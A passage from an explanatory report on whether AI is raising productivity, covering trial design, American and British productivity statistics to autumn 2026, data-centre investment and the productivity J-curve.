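As with computers, well-managed firms may be more likely to reorganise, and they would perform better even if they didn't. Suppose half of all firms have good managers, who raise productivity by 10% regardless, and redesigning work around AI adds 2 percentage points. If 80% of the well-managed firms redesign and only 20% of the others do, the firms that redesign gain an average of 10% and the rest gain 2%. The gap between the two groups is 8 points, four times the true effect of redesign.

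This problem affects the McKinsey survey and the comparison of AI-native firms most. It also affects *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which traces productivity gains from AI to knowledge that firms build up through experience, because well-run firms may learn faster. The start-up trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning who learned about reorganisation, but it did not vary the quality of the AI.

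A trial that varied both the AI model and the organisation of work would need four groups of similar workplaces. Two groups would get an older model and two a newer one, and one group in each pair would redesign its work. The table shows two invented sets of results for output per hour.

| | If better AI is enough | If the gains need both |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, existing work | 100 | 100 |
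| Older model, redesigned work | 105 | 105 |
| Newer model, existing work | 130 | 105 |
| Newer model, redesigned work | 135 | 135 |

When a firm buys the newer model and redesigns its work at the same time, its output rises from 100 to 135 in both cases. Only the two middle groups show whether the firm needed the redesign to get that increase.

AI Native Landscape describes a 2024 trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which 776 professionals developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Junior employees working without AI did worse than experienced ones, even in teams, but those with AI matched experienced teams. This supports the view that gains come from better performance rather than from reorganising production, since AI made up for missing experience. However, the trial did not compare weaker and stronger models, and pairing people is a much smaller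 change than redesigning a production process.

A better trial would assign whole offices or factories at random, because one employee can't redesign a process alone. It would also need workplaces that redesigned without AI, because redesign alone might explain the gains if the old arrangement was bad. It would have to last several years, since a one-year trial might record an older factory's early losses and miss any later recovery.

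## What national statistics show and what they may miss

American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, as we would expect if the gains in the workplace trials were spreading through the economy. But firms have also invested heavily and worked their staff and equipment harder, and economists can trace little of the faster growth to AI. The figures may miss part of AI's effect, because statisticians do not count most of what firms spend on finding new ways to work.

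### American productivity up to autumn 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its latest productivity figures on 5 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as output grew 3.7% and hours only 0.1%. An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output per hour actually grew 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

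A single quarter's growth rate is weak evidence about AI. From the third quarter of 2025 onwards, the annual rates were 5.2%, 1.6%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%, and AI's usefulness can't have fallen and recovered that sharply within a year. The first estimates are also unreliable. The Bureau initially put growth at 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4% for the second, then raised these figures to 0.8% and 2.1%.

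Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an average of 2.1% a year since 1947. Recent growth looks fast mainly because growth in the 2010s was slow.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

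### Running people and machines harder

Total factor productivity can rise without any improvement in production methods, because firms sometimes use their existing workers and capital more intensively. A restaurant, for example, serves more meals per hour on a busy night than on a quiet one with the same staff and ovens. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly series that tries to remove this effect by estimating "utilisation", or how intensively firms use their workers and capital. The table shows its figures for the whole business sector, as published in August 2026.

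| Growth, annual rate | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Utilisation | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

On these figures, firms got more from their workers and equipment entirely by using them more intensively. Technology is unlikely to have got worse. Nobody can directly observe how hard people work, so the adjustment is an estimate. The quarterly series also does not correct for firms' market power or for the movement of resources between industries. The Bureau's later revision of the second quarter would raise the −0.4% to about −0.2%, unless it also changed the estimate of utilisation.

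Frey used an earlier figure from this series to argue that there was no AI boom. Output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey wrote that the adjusted measure showed labour productivity growing only 0.2% over the year. The 0.2% is actually growth in total factor productivity, which also excludes the effect of extra capital. Comparing the two figures therefore exaggerates how much of the growth came from running people and machines harder.

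A longer period gives a more reliable picture. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares the years since 2023 with two earlier periods.

| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

After subtracting the effect of utilisation, Li finds that total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1-point acceleration in output per hour since 2023. Investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast during the computer boom as it has recently.

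As with computers, growth accounting can neither confirm nor rule out a gain from better technology that firms bought as new equipment.

If AI had caused the faster growth, we might expect productivity growth to have risen most in the industries that use AI most, as happened with computers in the late 1990s. Li compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution from professional services rose more than that from any other industry, but the other three did not contribute more than before. Two years of data are not enough to show whether AI caused the faster growth, especially in services such as education and finance, where output is hard to measure.

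### Building data centres and using AI

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies have to build the data centres that run it. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that this construction had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

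Most of the money goes on imports, which helps explain why the 0.3% may seem low for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. If the builders would otherwise have put up $1 billion worth of offices, the net gain to GDP is $2 billion.

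GDP growth alone doesn't show whether productivity has risen. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units in 1,000 hours. If people work 3 extra hours building data centres and produce 3 more units, GDP rises by 0.3% but output per hour stays the same. If AI instead lets people produce the 3 extra units in the original 1,000 hours, GDP and output per hour both rise by 0.3%.

AI companies' sales are also a poor measure of the gain. If an insurer pays $1 million for an AI service that proves useless, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million. But the insurer's contribution falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a firm spends on services from what it produces. Business spending on AI services therefore raises GDP only if the buyers produce more with them, or if the services are sold abroad.

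Carollo and colleagues find that the boom in data-centre construction has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods the centres need. These increases, together with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. So far, the effects of building AI are easier to see in national statistics than the effects of using it.

### Missing hours, better software and other gaps

Measured output per hour can rise because statisticians lower their estimates of hours worked. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. Together, the revision and a new quarter of data raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

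Some of those missing hours may in fact have been worked. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many American businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the staff numbers they report to the Bureau, but leave them out of their reports to state unemployment insurance schemes, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians later use the insurance reports to correct the staff numbers, so people can drop out of the count while still at work. If the missing share of all hours grew by half a percentage point in a year, measured productivity would grow about half a point too fast.

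National statistics could also miss gains from AI by recording better quality as higher prices. Carollo and colleagues suggest that software prices may have risen partly because developers have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $100 to $110 and the new features are worth the extra $10. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they will record no growth in output, although customers are getting 10% more.

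The headline productivity figures also leave out government, non-profit organisations and households, and cover only about 76% of GDP. If a state school uses AI to prepare lessons faster, the figures do not change. They also do not change if an office worker uses AI to finish a report in half the time and spends the time saved reading the news. The worker may be happier, but hours and output stay the same.

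How hours are measured can affect estimates of productivity growth, as it does in Britain. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as output rose 2.0% and hours fell 0.5%. These are the first quarterly figures to use a new method, which gives a higher estimate of productivity growth than the old one because the old survey recorded more hours.

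The British figures do not show whether AI contributed to growth. Year-on-year growth fell from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth. Since 2019, British output per hour has risen by 8.8%, about half the American increase, although firms in both countries can buy the same AI models.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend money on training, new procedures and experiments that they hope will pay off for years. This spending is investment in an economic sense, but statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson show how this can make productivity look lower than it is when a new technology arrives and higher than it is later. On a graph, the dip and later rise resemble the letter J.

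Suppose a firm normally produces 100 units a year. One year it diverts 5 units' worth of work to redesigning its processes. It sells only 95 units, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though it has also produced a redesign worth 5 units. The next year, the new process yields 5 extra units with the same staff and equipment. Output rises from 95 to 105 units, so measured productivity grows by 10.5%.

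If the benefit lasts only that one year, the firm has moved 5 units from one year to the next, and its three-year output is 300 units, the same as without the redesign. If the process keeps yielding 5 extra units every year, the firm is better off, but the 10.5% increase still overstates the improvement.

The paper's formula for the error is

*true growth = measured growth + (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))*

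Growth here means growth in total factor productivity. *I* is the visible investment in the new technology, *z* is its price per unit, and *zI/Y* is its share of output. *λ* is what a unit is worth to the firm once it is installed with everything needed to use it well. If every dollar spent on computers comes with two dollars of hidden investment, *λ/z* is 3 and the first bracket is 2. The last bracket is the growth of investment minus the growth of the capital stock built up by earlier investment.

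Measured productivity follows a J shape because statisticians leave hidden assets out of output when firms create them and out of inputs when firms use them. When a technology is new, investment in these assets grows faster than the stock of them, so the missing output matters more and measured productivity growth is too low. Later the stock grows faster, so the missing inputs matter more and measured productivity growth is too high.

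Suppose the first bracket is 2 and visible investment is 1% of output. If investment grows 30% a year and the stock grows 20%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points. Some years later, visible investment is 2% of output and grows only 5% a year, while the stock grows 15%. Measured growth is then too high by 0.4 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however much hidden investment there is.

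Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to American research, software and computer hardware. They estimated the hidden assets by calculating how much more stock market investors paid for firms with more of each kind of capital.

| Type of investment | Size of the J-curve |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Small, because spending and the accumulated stock had long grown at similar rates |
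| Software | Substantial, and still continuing in 2017 |
| Computer hardware | Smaller than for software |

After these adjustments, the level of American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The adjustments therefore raise annual growth after 2004 by only about 0.3 percentage points. Growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.5 points, so hidden investment in computing explains little of the slowdown.

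The method may work less well for AI because it assumes that hidden investment rises and falls with visible investment in the same technology. A firm that bought computers in the 1990s usually reorganised its own offices around them. With AI, a few technology companies build most of the data centres, while the customers that rent their services, such as insurers and hospitals, have to do the reorganising. Spending on chips could rise sharply while those customers reorganise very little. Stock prices are also an uncertain measure of hidden investment during a boom, because investors may be paying for profits they hope for rather than assets that firms have already built.

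### Why the gains are hard to see

Hidden investment is one of several possible reasons for AI's weak effect on national figures. Another is that people don't use AI enough yet. The figures Narayanan cited for generative AI's effect on labour productivity come from a 2024 study by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which estimated a total gain of about 0.1% to 0.9%. Spread over the roughly two years since ChatGPT's release, even the top of that range is less than half a point a year. The March 2026 update changed estimated growth since 2019 by 0.2 points a year, so a real gain from AI could easily be lost among the revisions.

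Slower steps in production could also limit overall gains, as when AI writes code faster than people can review it. The least encouraging possibility is that AI's true gains are small. Trials have found large improvements in some tasks, but researchers may have picked tasks that suit AI, and workers may spend the saved time on things of little value.

These explanations lead to different predictions for the next few years.

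| Reason for the weak effect | Measured productivity | What else we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment | Weak at first, then faster than true productivity once investment levels off | Firms spend much time on redesign and training, and early adopters recover first |
| Light use | Rises as people use AI for more of their working hours | Industries that use AI heavily pull ahead |
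| Weak links | Rises slowly until firms remove the main bottlenecks | Single tasks speed up, while queues and costs grow elsewhere |
| Small true gains | Barely changes, even after use becomes heavy | Multi-year trials of whole firms find little benefit |

Light use is the explanation with the most direct support, because surveys consistently find that few people use AI for much of their work. But it can't be the whole explanation if heavy users also gain little, as Li's figures for information and finance suggest. The evidence for hidden investment comes mainly from older American factories that became less productive after adopting AI.

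Several of these explanations may apply to the same firm. An insurer might use AI for one hour in twenty because it has not redesigned its claims process, and the redesign might stall because a regulator insists on human checks. Light use would then result from the other problems rather than being a separate cause.

The investment that national statistics miss consists largely of reorganisation, so a deep and lasting dip in measured productivity would support the view that gains from AI will take a long time because firms must reorganise first. If AI workers can fill existing jobs, firms need much less of this investment, and measured productivity should rise soon after the systems become good enough. A rapid rise without an earlier dip would therefore support the view that the gains come mainly from better performance.

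### Can a J-curve excuse any disappointing number?

Hidden investment in AI has to use up real working time, which limits how much weak productivity it can explain. Without this limit, no productivity figure could count against AI, because someone who believes in AI could attribute weak productivity to heavy hidden investment and strong productivity to that investment paying off.

If true productivity is growing 1 percentage point a year faster than the official figures show, hidden investment must rise by about 1% of output every year. After three years it would reach 3% of output, equivalent to every worker spending more than an hour of a 40-hour week on redesign and training. After ten years it would be four hours a week. A survey could easily detect that much activity, so the J-curve can explain a large unmeasured gain for a few years but not for decades.

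The formula also implies that measured productivity should begin to grow faster than true productivity when investment in AI stops growing faster than the stock of AI capital. If investment levels off and this upswing does not follow, either the hidden investment was small or firms wasted much of it. Failed and successful redesigns both reduce measured output at first, so a dip alone is not evidence of later gains.

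Testing this with national figures may take a long time, because the software J-curve was still continuing in 2017, decades after businesses began buying software. Data on individual firms can test the theory sooner. If it is right, firms that reorganised around AI early should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that started later. In the American factory data, young firms did pull ahead, but the oldest had not begun to recover by 2021.

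Today's figures fit a J-curve only loosely. Adjusted total factor productivity has fallen, which is consistent with the theory, but output per hour has not. Someone who thinks a large J-curve is under way must argue that output per hour would have grown faster than the measured 2% if statisticians had counted everything.

### Has the upswing begun?

In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts growth in 2025 at 2.1%, which weakens his case.

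Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has been more cautious. He has said that the economy could be on the verge of an AI-led acceleration, according to the investment commentary *Is productivity growth picking up*. Whether this happens matters for interest rates, because an economy that produces more per hour can grow faster without pushing up prices. If the central bank expects a boom that doesn't come, it may keep rates too low.

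Frey disputes that a boom is under way and thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI matched even the short-lived gains from computers. Baily and colleagues expect faster growth, but in the future. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, also considers the effect uncertain. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), she recommends looking for early signs in businesses as well as in the data, since transformations take time.

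The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses past growth to estimate the probability that the economy is now in a period of high productivity growth. Its statistical model treats the economy as alternating between long periods of high and low productivity growth, with temporary ups and downs in each. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation.

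Neither number is convincing evidence of a boom, but the evidence was similarly mixed in the 1990s. When the bank's economists ran the model using only data up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, and output per hour again gave the more optimistic result. The boom looked obvious only later, and people at the time had even less evidence than this test does, because it uses revised figures that did not yet exist.

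The resemblance to the mid-1990s gives some reason for hope, but that is a single case, and we remember it because a boom followed. To judge how reliable the signal is, we would also need to count the times when output per hour sped up, total factor productivity lagged behind and no boom came. Later figures give little support for optimism. Output per hour grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, but adjusted total factor productivity had fallen at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the previous two quarters.
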